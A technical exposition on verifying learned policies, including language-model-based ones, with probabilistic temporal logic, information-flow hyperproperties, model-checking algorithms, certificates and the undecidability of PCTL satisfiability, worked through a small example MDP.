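# Verifying Learned Policies Against Probabilistic Temporal Logic and Information-Flow Properties

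## Policies, probabilities over time, and properties that compare runs

Formal verification uses calculations on a mathematical model of a system to prove that the system meets its specification. The system may have learned its behaviour, as when a neural network steers a robot or a language model issues commands to other software. Many requirements on such systems are bounds on the probability of an event over time, such as a robot colliding on at most one trip in a hundred. Others concern secrecy. For example, someone watching an assistant should not be able to infer a user's diagnosis from its actions. Probabilistic model checking provides the mathematics for the bounds, and computer security provides the mathematics for secrecy. Both start from the same model of a system that makes choices in an uncertain environment.

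### Markov decision processes and learned policies

That model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, defines it as a finite set of states with one starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function Tr. For each state s and each action a available there, Tr(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. States have labels such as "goal" or "collision", which requirements use to refer to them. An MDP usually also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action and is used in training but not needed for verification.

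A policy is the rule that picks the action. In Gross's paper every policy is memoryless and deterministic, meaning that the current state alone fixes exactly one action. In general a policy may also choose at random or take the past into account. Once a policy makes all the choices, only chance remains. If a memoryless policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the system moves from s to s′ with probability

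Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a)(s′).

The induced Markov chain is the purely random system with these probabilities. A run (also called a path or trace) is one execution of this chain, an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. A system that stops counts as staying in its last state forever.

A policy is learned if its rule comes from training. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts the weights of a neural network to increase the expected reward. The network receives the state as a list of numbers, such as position and fuel level, and returns one number per action. The policy takes the action with the largest number, or draws an action at random with probabilities computed from these numbers.

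A language model can fill the same role without training on the task. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, build such a policy from three functions, π(s) = O(f(I(s))). The encoder I turns the state into a written prompt, the language model f answers it, and the parser O turns the answer into an action. In one of their test environments, a four-by-four sheet of ice with holes in it, the prompt contains the rules, the agent's current position and an instruction to answer with a single word such as LEFT. If the answer names no valid action, the parser falls back on a default or raises an error. Because the policy consists of all three functions, rewording the prompt makes a different policy. In Gross's later paper, a language model writes the weights of a small network directly as numbers, with no training run. These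 origins make little difference to verification, because each yields a function from states to actions that nobody wrote as readable rules.

Requirements on a policy have to cover whole runs, because testing its decisions one by one is not enough. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that a policy influences which states it meets next, so small errors compound, and a policy that is robust at every single step can still become unsafe over a long horizon. If a policy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step, a tester might well never observe a failure, but the chance of at least one failure over a thousand steps is about 63%.

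### A running example

A very small MDP is enough to illustrate most of what follows. Picture a software agent about to carry out a request. From the state "ready" it has two actions:

- "check" leads to "done" with probability 0.8 and back to "ready" with probability 0.2;
- "act" leads to "done" with probability 0.9 and to "harm" with probability 0.1.

The states "done" and "harm" are both final. A private bit h, which could record whether the user has a certain medical condition, is set to 0 or 1 at the start and never changes. The learned policy has access to h. It chooses "act" with probability 0.25 if h = 0 and with probability 0.5 if h = 1, and otherwise it chooses "check". Because h is part of the state, there are six states rather than three, and two possible starting states.

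The formula above gives the induced chain. For example, when h = 0, the agent moves from "ready" to "done" with probability 0.75 · 0.8 + 0.25 · 0.9 = 0.825.

| One step from "ready" to | h = 0 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "done" | 0.825 | 0.85 |
| "ready" | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| "harm" | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Two worries arise. The agent may do harm too often, and someone who watches it may learn something about h.

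### PCTL: bounds on probabilities over time

Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, is a formal language for the worry about harm. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, give its modern syntax, which has two layers. State formulas are true or false in a state:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | P(Φ) ⋈ r

Here a is a label, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ⋈ is a comparison such as ≤ or ≥, and r is a fixed rational number between 0 and 1. Path formulas are true or false of a run:

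Φ ::= X φ | φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₁ Uᵏ φ₂

Their meanings, with two common abbreviations, are as follows.

- X φ, "next": φ holds in the state after the first.
- φ₁ U φ₂, "until": φ₂ holds at some point of the run, and φ₁ holds in every state before it.
- φ₁ Uᵏ φ₂, "step-bounded until": the same, with φ₂ reached after at most k steps.
- F φ, "eventually", short for true U φ: φ holds in some state of the run.
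- G φ, "always": φ holds in every state of the run, so that no state satisfying ¬φ ever occurs.

The threshold formula P(Φ) ⋈ r connects the layers. It is true in a state s if p ⋈ r, where p is the probability that a run from s satisfies Φ. The probability of all runs that share a finite beginning is the product of the transition probabilities along that beginning. In the example with h = 0, the runs that begin "ready", "ready", "done" have probability 0.15 · 0.825 = 0.12375. Standard measure theory extends these probabilities to every set of runs that a PCTL formula can describe.

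Three formulas, read aloud:

1. P(F harm) ≤ 0.05. "The probability of ever reaching harm is at most 0.05."
2. P(¬harm U³ done) ≥ 0.9. "With probability at least 0.9, the run reaches done within three steps and does not pass through harm on the way."
3. P(G (P(X harm) ≤ 0.03)) ≥ 0.9. "With probability at least 0.9, the run only ever visits states from which the chance of harm at the next step is at most 0.03."

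The last formula has a threshold inside a threshold, which the two-layer syntax allows. In "ready", the inner part is true when h = 0, where the chance of harm at the next step is 0.025, and false when h = 1, where the chance is 0.05. The whole formula is therefore false for h = 1, because every run starts in a state that violates the inner condition. Checking the bound P(F harm) ≤ 0.05 takes more work, because the agent can return to "ready" any number of times before it finishes.

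The choice of operator matters in practice. Gross considers a robot that must reach a goal without colliding, and states two properties for it, P(F collision) ≤ 0.01 and P(¬collision U goal) ≥ 0.99. A robot that never moves satisfies the first property but fails the second, which requires it to reach the goal.

### Why an average reward does not set a bound

Gross argues that adding a heavy penalty for harm to the reward in reinforcement learning only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a probability bound. The running example makes this objection precise.

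Suppose each step costs d, because users dislike waiting, and harm costs c. Let N be the average number of steps under some policy and H its probability of harm. "Check" forever takes 1.25 steps on average and never does harm. "Act" at once takes one step and does harm with probability 0.1. Every other policy lies on the line between these two, N = 1.25 − 2.5H, so its average cost is

dN + cH = 1.25d + (c − 2.5d) · H.

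If c is greater than 2.5d, the policy with no harm has the highest expected reward. If c is less than 2.5d, the policy with the most harm does, and its harm probability of 0.1 is twice the permitted 0.05. If c equals 2.5d, every policy has the same expected reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish an agent within the bound from one outside it. Someone who accepts a 5% risk and wants speed needs the policy with H = 0.05, which takes 1.125 steps on average. No choice of c and d makes that policy the only optimal one.

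Rewards can measure harm. If a run receives −1 on entering "harm" and nothing otherwise, the average reward is minus the harm probability. Maximising this reward does not impose a threshold on that probability, but one can be added as a separate constraint. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) does this for the task of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. It recasts the task as a constrained average-reward MDP, with a second function c alongside the reward r and a required level δ, so the bound remains separate from the reward.

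The same difficulty arises beyond this toy example. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and what they call modal tasks. For each class, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a single Markovian reward function to express a task, and they find that most tasks in each class don't meet them.

### Properties that compare runs

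PCTL classifies each run separately. A run either reaches "harm" or does not, and the threshold formula compares the total probability of the runs that do with a fixed number. Secrecy can't be checked this way, because a leak can only be identified by comparing runs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes properties of single runs to properties of sets of runs. An ordinary property of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call a trace property, is a set P of permitted runs. A system with set of runs T satisfies it if T ⊆ P, that is, if every run is permitted. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. A hyperproperty is a set **H** of permitted systems, each given as a set of runs, and T satisfies it if T ∈ **H**. One of their examples is a service contract that requires the mean response time over all runs together to stay below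 one second. The runs cannot be checked separately, because a slow run is acceptable when enough other runs are fast. They could be if the contract instead limited the mean within each run.

Strictly speaking, this definition makes a PCTL bound a requirement on the whole system too, much like the mean response time. It still differs from a secrecy requirement, because a single run shows whether harm was reached, while determining whether the secret was revealed requires comparing runs.

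The secrecy requirement itself is older than the general notion. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, model a system as a deterministic state machine. Users issue commands, each command changes the state in a fixed way, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Take a sequence w of commands by various users, and write wᵤ for what user u sees after it. For a group G of users, let p_G(w) be the same sequence with all of G's commands deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

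wᵤ = p_G(w)ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In words, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen if the first group had done nothing. Later work labels the data instead of the users, as high if it must stay hidden and low if the observer may see it. Noninterference then requires that changing the high inputs changes nothing the observer sees. For the machines just described, the definitions based on deleting and changing are equivalent. If two sequences differ only in their high commands, deleting those commands leaves the same sequence, so the observer must see the same thing in both cases.

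Why can no test on single runs capture this? Take a deterministic version of the running example, with an observer who sees only the agent's first action. Let the agent play "check" if h = 0 and "act" if h = 1. It has two kinds of run as far as secrecy is concerned:

- run A: h = 0, and the observer sees "check";
- run B: h = 1, and the observer sees "act".

Together, runs A and B reveal h completely. Suppose that some set P of permitted runs captured noninterference. An agent that always plays "check" reveals nothing about h, so P must permit all its runs, including run A. By the same reasoning, P must permit run B, because an agent that always plays "act" also reveals nothing. But then P permits every run of the leaking agent, so that agent passes the test. Whether run A is part of a leak depends on what would have happened had h been 1, and run A contains no record of that.

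*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives the same leak as a one-line program, l := h, which copies a high variable into a low one. It also gives a less obvious variant, "if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 0", which never copies the secret but still lets the observer infer it from l.

Ordinary temporal logics have the same limitation. Some, such as computation tree logic (CTL), on which PCTL is modelled, include the phrases "for all runs" and "for some run". But *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) points out that only one run is in scope at any place in such a formula, so no part of the formula can relate two runs. PCTL replaces those phrases with probabilities and compares each probability with a fixed number r, so it cannot express that the probability of seeing "act" must be the same for h = 0 as for h = 1. That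 is the natural property to check for the learned policy in the running example, because with random choices an observer may see either action whatever the value of h.

A guarantee about single runs of a system with open choices still holds after somebody settles those choices, because settling them only removes runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that a hyperproperty may not hold afterward. Their example is a system that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. One permitted way of settling the choice is to output the secret every time, which reveals it. Training a policy settles the open choices in an MDP, so a hyperproperty proved for the MDP may not hold under the trained policy.

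### How hard a question can be

Verification questions differ enormously in difficulty, and computer scientists grade them by how the work grows with the size n of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) defines the standard grades:

- **Polynomial time (P):** some algorithm always answers within about nᵏ steps for a fixed k, which serves as the usual mathematical stand-in for "efficient".
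- **NP:** whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof of it that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may be much harder.
- **PSPACE:** some algorithm answers with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPTIME:** some algorithm answers within 2 to the power p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial.
- **Undecidable:** no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, the classic case being Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops.

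Each of the four classes contains the ones before it, and EXPTIME contains problems that are provably outside P. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it by an easy computation, and complete if it also belongs to the class. In practice, a method that needs 17n steps handles an input of size one billion in under a minute, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps can fail to finish within a lifetime on an input of size one hundred.

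In complexity results about policies, the size n often counts the states of the MDP. But people write MDPs as short programs with variables, and thirty yes-or-no variables are enough to produce more than a billion states. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the length of the description. An undecidability result rules out a single method that works for all inputs, but many particular inputs may still be easy. For example, compilers routinely analyse ordinary programs, although the halting problem has no general solution.

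## How a PCTL property is checked

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a model satisfies a formula. For PCTL and a finite Markov chain, the algorithm determines for each state, not only the starting state, whether the formula is true there. This is necessary because a formula can contain one probability threshold inside another, and the outer one depends on whether the inner one holds in states that the run visits later.

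### Labelling the states of a chain

The algorithm works through the formula from the inside out, labeling each state with the subformulas that are true there. In the running example with h = 0, it checks P(G (P(X harm) ≤ 0.03)) ≥ 0.9 by starting with the inner formula, P(X harm) ≤ 0.03. The probability that the next state is "harm" is 0.025 from "ready", 0 from "done", and 1 from "harm", which the system never leaves. The inner formula therefore holds in "ready" and "done", and the algorithm gives both states a new label, say "calm". It then checks P(G calm) ≥ 0.9, which has no nesting. Each subformula needs one such pass, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

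"And" and "not" only require looking up labels, and "next" requires one sum over the outgoing transitions. "Always" can be computed from "eventually". Only the state "harm" lacks the label "calm", so P(G calm) = 1 − P(F harm). Most of the computation is for "until", which includes "eventually" as a special case.

For φ₁ U φ₂, two searches of the transition graph first find the states with probability exactly 0 or 1. The first search runs backward from the states where φ₂ holds, through states where φ₁ holds, and finds every state from which the formula can be satisfied. All other states have probability 0. The second search runs backward from those probability-0 states, through states where φ₁ holds and φ₂ does not, and finds every state from which the formula can fail. The states it does not reach have probability 1. For F harm, "done" has probability 0 and "harm" has probability 1. The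 searches depend only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities, so rounding errors cannot affect them.

Every state still undecided gets an unknown, which equals the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. With h = 0 only "ready" is left, and its equation is

x = 0.825 · 0 + 0.15 · x + 0.025 · 1, or x = 0.025 + 0.15x.

The solution is x = 0.025/0.85 = 1/34, about 0.029, so P(F harm) ≤ 0.05 is true and P(F harm) ≤ 0.02 is false. The nested formula is also true, because 1 − 1/34 is about 0.97. With h = 1, the equation is x = 0.05 + 0.10x, which gives x = 1/18, about 0.056. The learned policy therefore meets the 5% bound when the private bit h is 0 but not when it is 1.

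The graph search also makes the solution unique. "Done" leads only to itself, so its equation would be y = y, which any number satisfies. Once the search has set y to 0, a chain with n undecided states gives n linear equations with exactly one solution, which Gaussian elimination finds in about n³ operations.

Checking a step-bounded formula doesn't require solving equations. Let xₖ be the probability of reaching "harm" from "ready" within k steps. Then x₀ = 0 and xₖ = 0.025 + 0.15xₖ₋₁, so x₁ = 0.025 and x₂ = 0.02875. In a larger chain, each step multiplies the matrix of transition probabilities by the vector of current values, so a bound of k steps takes k multiplications.

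*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names PRISM and Storm as the two main tools for such checks. The user supplies a formula and a model, usually as a short program, and the tool builds the states and calculates the result. Both tools can return the probability instead of a yes or no. *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2021) recommends asking for the probability because it shows the margin and allows comparison after later updates. In the example, a yes for h = 0 and a no for h = 1 would not show that the second case misses the bound by little more than half a percentage point.

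### All policies at once

An MDP leaves the choice of action open, so the standard question is whether the formula holds under every policy. For P(F harm) ≤ 0.05, this depends on the highest probability of harm that any policy can produce. The labelling and the graph searches carry over with small changes, and the equation gains a maximum over the actions. For "check" and "act", in that order, it reads

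x = max(0.2x, 0.1),

and the solution is x = 0.1. The worst policy acts at once. For a lower bound such as P(F done) ≥ 0.9, a minimum takes the place of the maximum.

Policies that randomise or remember the past cannot make this worst case any worse, because memoryless deterministic policies are enough to attain the maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching a set of states (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026, *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*). There are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, but too many to try one by one. For example, a model with a hundred states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Three standard methods avoid this enumeration.

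Linear programming turns the maximum into inequalities, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives the encoding. Each state s has a variable xₛ, fixed at 1 in target states and at 0 in states that cannot reach the target. For each action available in any other state, xₛ must be at least the weighted average of the successors' values. A solver then minimizes the sum of the variables. In the example, the constraints are x ≥ 0.2x and x ≥ 0.1, and the smallest solution is 0.1.

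Value iteration starts with 1 in the target states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. In the example, the value goes from 0 to max(0, 0.1) = 0.1 and stays there. Usually the values keep rising towards the true probabilities without reaching them.

Policy iteration starts from an arbitrary policy, solves the linear equations of the chain that policy induces, and switches each state to the action with the best value under that solution. It repeats this until no switch improves the value. If the starting policy is "check", the harm probability is 0 and "act" would give 0.1, so the method switches to "act". The value is then 0.1 and "check" would give only 0.02, so the method stops.

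The MDP thus violates the 0.05 bound, although the learned policy with h = 0 does harm with probability only 0.029. A bound over all policies can reject a safe learned policy merely because an unsafe one exists. But if the bound holds for all policies, it still holds after any retraining. To judge one policy, a verifier builds the Markov chain induced by that policy and checks the bound on the chain. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, checked both the full MDP and the induced chain for a neural network trained to avoid two moving obstacles. The trained policy collided in fewer than 100 steps with probability 0.84, and the worst policy with probability 1.

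The best policy for one property can be mediocre for another. Volk and colleagues use the example of Orchard, a cooperative children's game in which players throw a die to pick fruit before a raven arrives. The best policy for winning the game succeeds with probability 0.631. Storm can extract that policy and check other formulas on the Markov chain it induces. Under that policy, the players pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, while a policy aimed at picking the cherries does so with probability 0.912.

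In a nested formula, each threshold ranges over all policies separately. Finding one policy that makes the entire formula true is a different and much harder problem.

### What the cost depends on

Linear programs have polynomial-time algorithms, so a PCTL formula without step bounds can be checked in time polynomial in the number of states, for MDPs as well as for chains. Hartmanns and colleagues know of no other polynomial-time approach for MDPs, since value iteration and policy iteration can both take exponentially long. In practice, though, linear programming tends to do worse than these methods. On 80 benchmark problems with a 15-minute limit each, plain value iteration in Storm solved 74 correctly, while the best linear-programming solver solved 47.

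The work of checking a step-bounded property grows with the bound k, so it can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write k. A bound of a million steps, for example, takes only seven digits. *Value Iteration with Guessing* cites a result that computing an optimal policy for a given horizon is EXPTIME-complete when the horizon is written in binary. This growth hardly matters for bounds of a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

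Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes more computation to check than PCTL. It allows temporal operators directly inside one another, as in P(G (request → F answer)) ≥ 0.9, which means "with probability at least 0.9, every request eventually gets an answer". PCTL requires a probability threshold around the inner F, which lets the algorithm replace the inner formula with a label. This isn't possible in LTL because whether "F answer" holds depends on the rest of the run. An LTL checker instead translates the formula into an automaton that tracks which obligations are still open during the run, combines the automaton with the MDP, and solves a reachability problem on the product. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), checking an MDP takes time doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for length n, but linear in the length of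 a PCTL-style formula. In both cases the time is polynomial in the size of the MDP.

People write short formulas, so the size of the MDP is usually the bottleneck. A state fixes the value of every variable, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is known as state explosion, and Orchard is a small example. The full game has four trees with four pieces of fruit each, and a raven that starts five steps away. There are 5⁴ = 625 ways to fill the trees and six positions for the raven, which gives 3,749 situations between throws after excluding the impossible one in which the trees are empty and the raven has also arrived. The game is still going on in 3,120 of them, and each of these leads to six further states, one for each face of the die. The total is 22,469 states, which matches Storm's count. Adding a fifth fruit tree, with its own face on the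 die, would raise the total to 128,089. A toy version with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away has 90 states.

Compact representations can help. Storm can store a model as a decision diagram, a graph in which identical parts of the transition table share a node. For Orchard, 946 nodes represent 44,954 transitions. Storm can also merge states that behave alike, which removes 95% of Orchard's states. Such savings depend on regularities in the model, and finding them takes time. On almost all of Hartmanns and colleagues' 80 problems, merging the states took more time than it saved. Another approach, used by the tool PET, explores only the part of the model that matters for the answer. In the MDP performance comparison in the 2023 tool competition report, *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), Storm was faster than PET on every benchmark except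 one, where only a very small part of the model mattered.

### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration usually approaches the answer without reaching it, so a program needs a rule for stopping. For years the common rule was to stop when a round changed the values by less than some small amount, such as 10⁻⁶. This rule can stop too early, because the values may be rising slowly while still far from the answer.

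Suppose that each step from "ready" leads to "harm" with probability 10⁻⁷, to "done" with the same probability, and otherwise back to "ready". By symmetry, the true probability of eventually reaching "harm" is 1/2. The first round raises the computed value from 0 to 10⁻⁷, a change below the limit, so the program stops and reports 10⁻⁷. A limit on the relative change still stops the program too early. If the program stops when a round adds less than a millionth of the current value, it runs for about 900,000 rounds and reports 0.083.

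*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) acknowledges that plain value iteration is accurate enough on most case studies. Hartmanns and colleagues tested it on 80 problems, counting a result as wrong if it was off by more than a thousandth of the true value. It was wrong on 5 problems in Storm and 7 in mcsta, another model checker. They also tested 200 MDPs from an application that monitors running systems. These models repeatedly return to their starting state, which slows convergence, and value iteration was wrong on many of them.

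Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but programs usually run them with rounded numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of MDPs in which a player needs n lucky steps in a row to reach the end of a chain, and can at any time jump to a fifty-fifty gamble instead. The lowest and highest probabilities of winning are 1/3 and 2/3. For n = 20, plain value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500. Storm's policy iteration was correct only up to n = 20. The nine linear-programming solvers each failed above some value of n between 18 and 34, mostly by returning 1/2 for both probabilities. Storm's exact arithmetic, which keeps every number as a fraction, was correct but took longer.

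The standard repair for value iteration is to approach the answer from both sides. Interval iteration runs a second sequence that starts from 1 instead of 0, and stops when the two are close enough. For the learned policy with h = 0, the values for "ready" are:

| Round | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.02875 | 0.05125 |
| 3 | 0.0293 | 0.0327 |

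The true value, 1/34, always lies between the two. One round is enough to refute the bound of 0.02, and three are enough to prove the bound of 0.05.

In an MDP, the upper sequence can get stuck above the correct value. If the agent has a third action, "wait", that always leads back to "ready", the equation becomes x = max(x, 0.2x, 0.1). Every number from 0.1 to 1 solves this equation, and the upper sequence stays at 1 forever. The cause is an end component, a set of states in which some policy can remain forever. Tools therefore merge each end component into a single state before they start.

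Later variants mainly save time. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes its upper bounds along the way instead of starting from 1. Optimistic value iteration runs the plain method first, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests whether the guess is valid. In Storm, none of the three variants gave a wrong result on the 80 problems, and interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77. Hartmanns and colleagues found that none of them was clearly best. The extra time needed for soundness can be small. On Orchard, Volk and colleagues measured 0.018 seconds for the optimistic variant and 0.015 for the plain one.

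Even a sound method gives only an interval for the probability, and it can't decide whether a property holds if the threshold lies inside that interval. When Volk and colleagues relaxed Storm's precision setting from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the reported chance of winning the game Orchard fell from 0.631 to 0.582. Someone who needed a chance of at least 0.6 would have wrongly concluded from the second result that the requirement wasn't met.

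### Certificates for the result

A sound algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly. In mcsta, the three sound variants gave 2, 12 and 13 wrong results, which Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least partly to errors in the tool's code for merging end components. One remedy is to have the tool return a certificate, which is a function on states that proves the bound if it meets certain locally checkable conditions. A much simpler program can then check those conditions to confirm the result.

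*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) certifies an upper bound with one number per state, chosen so that a round of value iteration raises none of them. For the learned policy with h = 0, the numbers 0.03 for "ready", 0 for "done" and 1 for "harm" work, because the round changes the number for "ready" to 0.025 + 0.15 · 0.03 = 0.0295, which is below 0.03. The harm probability is therefore at most 0.03, since the values in value iteration from below start no higher than these numbers, never exceed them, and converge to the true probabilities. Optimistic value iteration tests its guess in the same way, and the constraints of the linear program express the same condition.

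To certify a lower bound, Chatterjee and colleagues reverse the inequality and add a second number for each state, an upper limit on its distance from the target. This number must be finite wherever the claimed probability is positive. Without it, the value 1 in all three states would pass, because "done" leads only to itself and keeps its value of 1, and the average for "ready" is then also 1. The check would wrongly certify that harm is certain. The added rule is that a state's distance must be at least one more than that of its nearest successor. "Done" has no successor but itself, so no finite distance satisfies the rule and its claimed probability has to be 0. With distance 1 for "ready", the value 0.029 passes, since 0.025 + 0.15 · 0.029 is slightly more than 0.029. This certifies that the bound 0.02 fails. For the highest probability over all policies in an MDP, the distances may use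 only actions that support the claimed values.

Rounding is again the main practical obstacle, because an error in the last digit can break an inequality. Chatterjee and colleagues made Storm round in the safe direction and damped each update slightly to keep the values moving strictly in one direction. Together with exact policy iteration, this produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per run. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary check when using exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long when using interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and those with more than ten million usually exceeded the time limit.

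The program that checks the certificates has a correctness proof verified by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The checker usually finishes within 30 seconds for models of up to about a million states. During development, the certificates exposed several bugs in the new Storm code. The proof does not cover the translation of the user's model description into the MDP or the code that reads and writes the files, so an error in either can still go unnoticed.

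## PCTL questions that no algorithm can answer

Checking a PCTL formula without step bounds takes polynomial time, for chains and for MDPs. Other questions about the same formulas have no algorithm at all, and they sound similar enough to be confused with it:

- Model checking: does this model satisfy the formula?
- Satisfiability: does any Markov chain satisfy the formula?
- Policy synthesis: does this MDP have a policy whose induced chain satisfies the formula?
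- Synthesis under partial observation: does the MDP have such a policy if the policy sees only part of the state?

### Whether any model satisfies the formula

Satisfiability matters because a specification can contradict itself. Křetínský and Rotar (2018), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL*, list consistency checking as one use of satisfiability. For example, no system satisfies P(F harm) ≤ 0.05 ∧ P(G ¬harm) ≤ 0.9, because the second part requires the probability of harm to be at least 0.1. A contradiction spread over dozens of nested thresholds might be harder to see.

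For the non-probabilistic logic CTL, an algorithm can find every such contradiction. Each satisfiable CTL formula has a model at most exponentially larger than the formula, so only finitely many candidates matter. PCTL has no such bound, and some formulas have only infinite models. One of them is

P(G (¬harm ∧ P(F harm) > 0)) > 0,

or "with positive probability, harm never happens although it always remains possible". In a finite chain, if harm is possible from every state that a run visits, its chance within some fixed number of steps never falls below some fixed positive value. The run then avoids harm forever with probability 0. In an infinite chain the danger can fade. If the chance of harm is 1/4 at the first step and halves at every later step, the run escapes forever with probability (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)…, or about 0.58.

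In 2025, Chodil and Kučera proved that PCTL satisfiability is Σ¹₁-hard, settling a question that had been open for more than 30 years. Σ¹₁-hardness is much stronger than undecidability. The halting problem is undecidable, but if a program halts, running it will eventually confirm this. A Σ¹₁-hard problem has no procedure that can reliably confirm even one of its two answers, and access to a device that solved the halting problem would not change this. The result holds even for formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always".

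Chodil and Kučera's proof translates a counter machine into a formula. A counter machine is a program with two counters, each holding a non-negative integer. Its instructions test a counter for zero, raise or lower the counters, and jump to another instruction, sometimes with a choice of where to jump. Deciding whether some sequence of choices makes the machine return to given instructions infinitely often is known to be Σ¹₁-hard. The formula has a model exactly when such a sequence exists.

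A model of this formula has to store integers of any size, although the formula mentions only finitely many labels. The proof therefore stores a counter value in probabilities. It picks two path formulas and lets their probabilities v₁ and v₂ in a state represent the integer. Some fixed pair stands for 0, and adding 1 means applying

Inc(v₁, v₂) = (λ/(1 − v₁), λv₂/(1 − v₁)),

where λ is a constant below 1/4. With λ = 0.16 and the pair (0.5, 0.5) for zero, which are rounder numbers than those in the proof, the code begins as follows.

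| Counter | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.209 | 0.008 |

Any such code faces an apparently fatal objection. A state that represents 1 can be replaced with two states that have the same labels, each reached with half the original probability. If one has the pair (0.30, 0.14) and the other has (0.34, 0.18), the averages are still 0.32 and 0.16. If the split also preserves the average of every other probability in the formula, all earlier states satisfy the same formulas as before. But neither new state represents an integer, so the simulation fails without violating the formula.

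Convex geometry closes this loophole. Plotted in the plane, the pairs in the table are corners of a convex region that lies above the line segments joining them. A corner is never an average of other points in the region, so if every pair in the model lies in the region, splitting a state that represents an integer can only produce states with the same pair. In the example, (0.34, 0.18) lies just outside the region. A single probability would not be enough, because its values lie on a line segment, which has only two corners.

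The formula must also keep all pairs inside the region. Let Dec be the inverse of Inc. The formula requires that whenever a pair v occurs in the simulation and does not represent 0, Dec(v) is an average of pairs that also occur. If some pairs lay outside the region, Dec would move the one farthest out, in a suitable sense, across a straight line that has all the occurring pairs on the other side. The result could not be an average of those pairs, so the requirement would fail. An infinite model may have no farthest pair, so the proof uses a limit of pairs instead.

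Another trick makes two unknown probabilities p and q equal, even though PCTL compares probabilities only with constants. The formula adds a third event, with probability κ, that doesn't overlap with the other two events, and requires both p + κ = δ and q + κ = δ for the same constant δ.

One consequence of the theorem is that PCTL has no sound and complete proof system. If it had one, a program could list all proofs and thereby every valid formula (one that is true in all states of all chains). A specification is inconsistent exactly when its negation is valid, so the program would eventually find every inconsistent specification, which the theorem rules out. A tool can still prove that particular specifications are inconsistent, but no sound tool can do so for all of them.

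The problem remains undecidable when the model must be finite. Chodil and Kučera (2024), in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, point out that an algorithm can decide whether a model with n states exists by translating the question into a statement about real numbers. Trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore finds a finite model if there is one. For the search to stop when there is none, it would need a computable limit on the size of the model, and their undecidability proof shows that no such limit exists. They also give a formula that requires larger and larger finite models as two of its numerical constants change, while its structure stays the same.

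Chodil and Kučera also argued in their 2024 preprint that general satisfiability is undecidable. In their 2025 paper, they cite the published version for finite models only. They write that its construction does not imply the general result, and that some of its crucial tools apply only to finite chains. Chakraborty and Katoen had earlier argued for Σ¹₁-hardness in a 2015 preprint, *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability*. They used a formula to describe an MDP, reducing policy synthesis, already known to be Σ¹₁-hard, to satisfiability. Křetínský and Rotar still listed the general problem as open in 2018. Chodil and Kučera describe it as unresolved until their 2025 paper, and cite later work by Chakraborty and Katoen only for a decidable fragment.

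Several restrictions on the formulas make satisfiability decidable:

- In qualitative PCTL, every threshold is =0, >0, =1 or <1. Satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete, whether or not the model must be finite.
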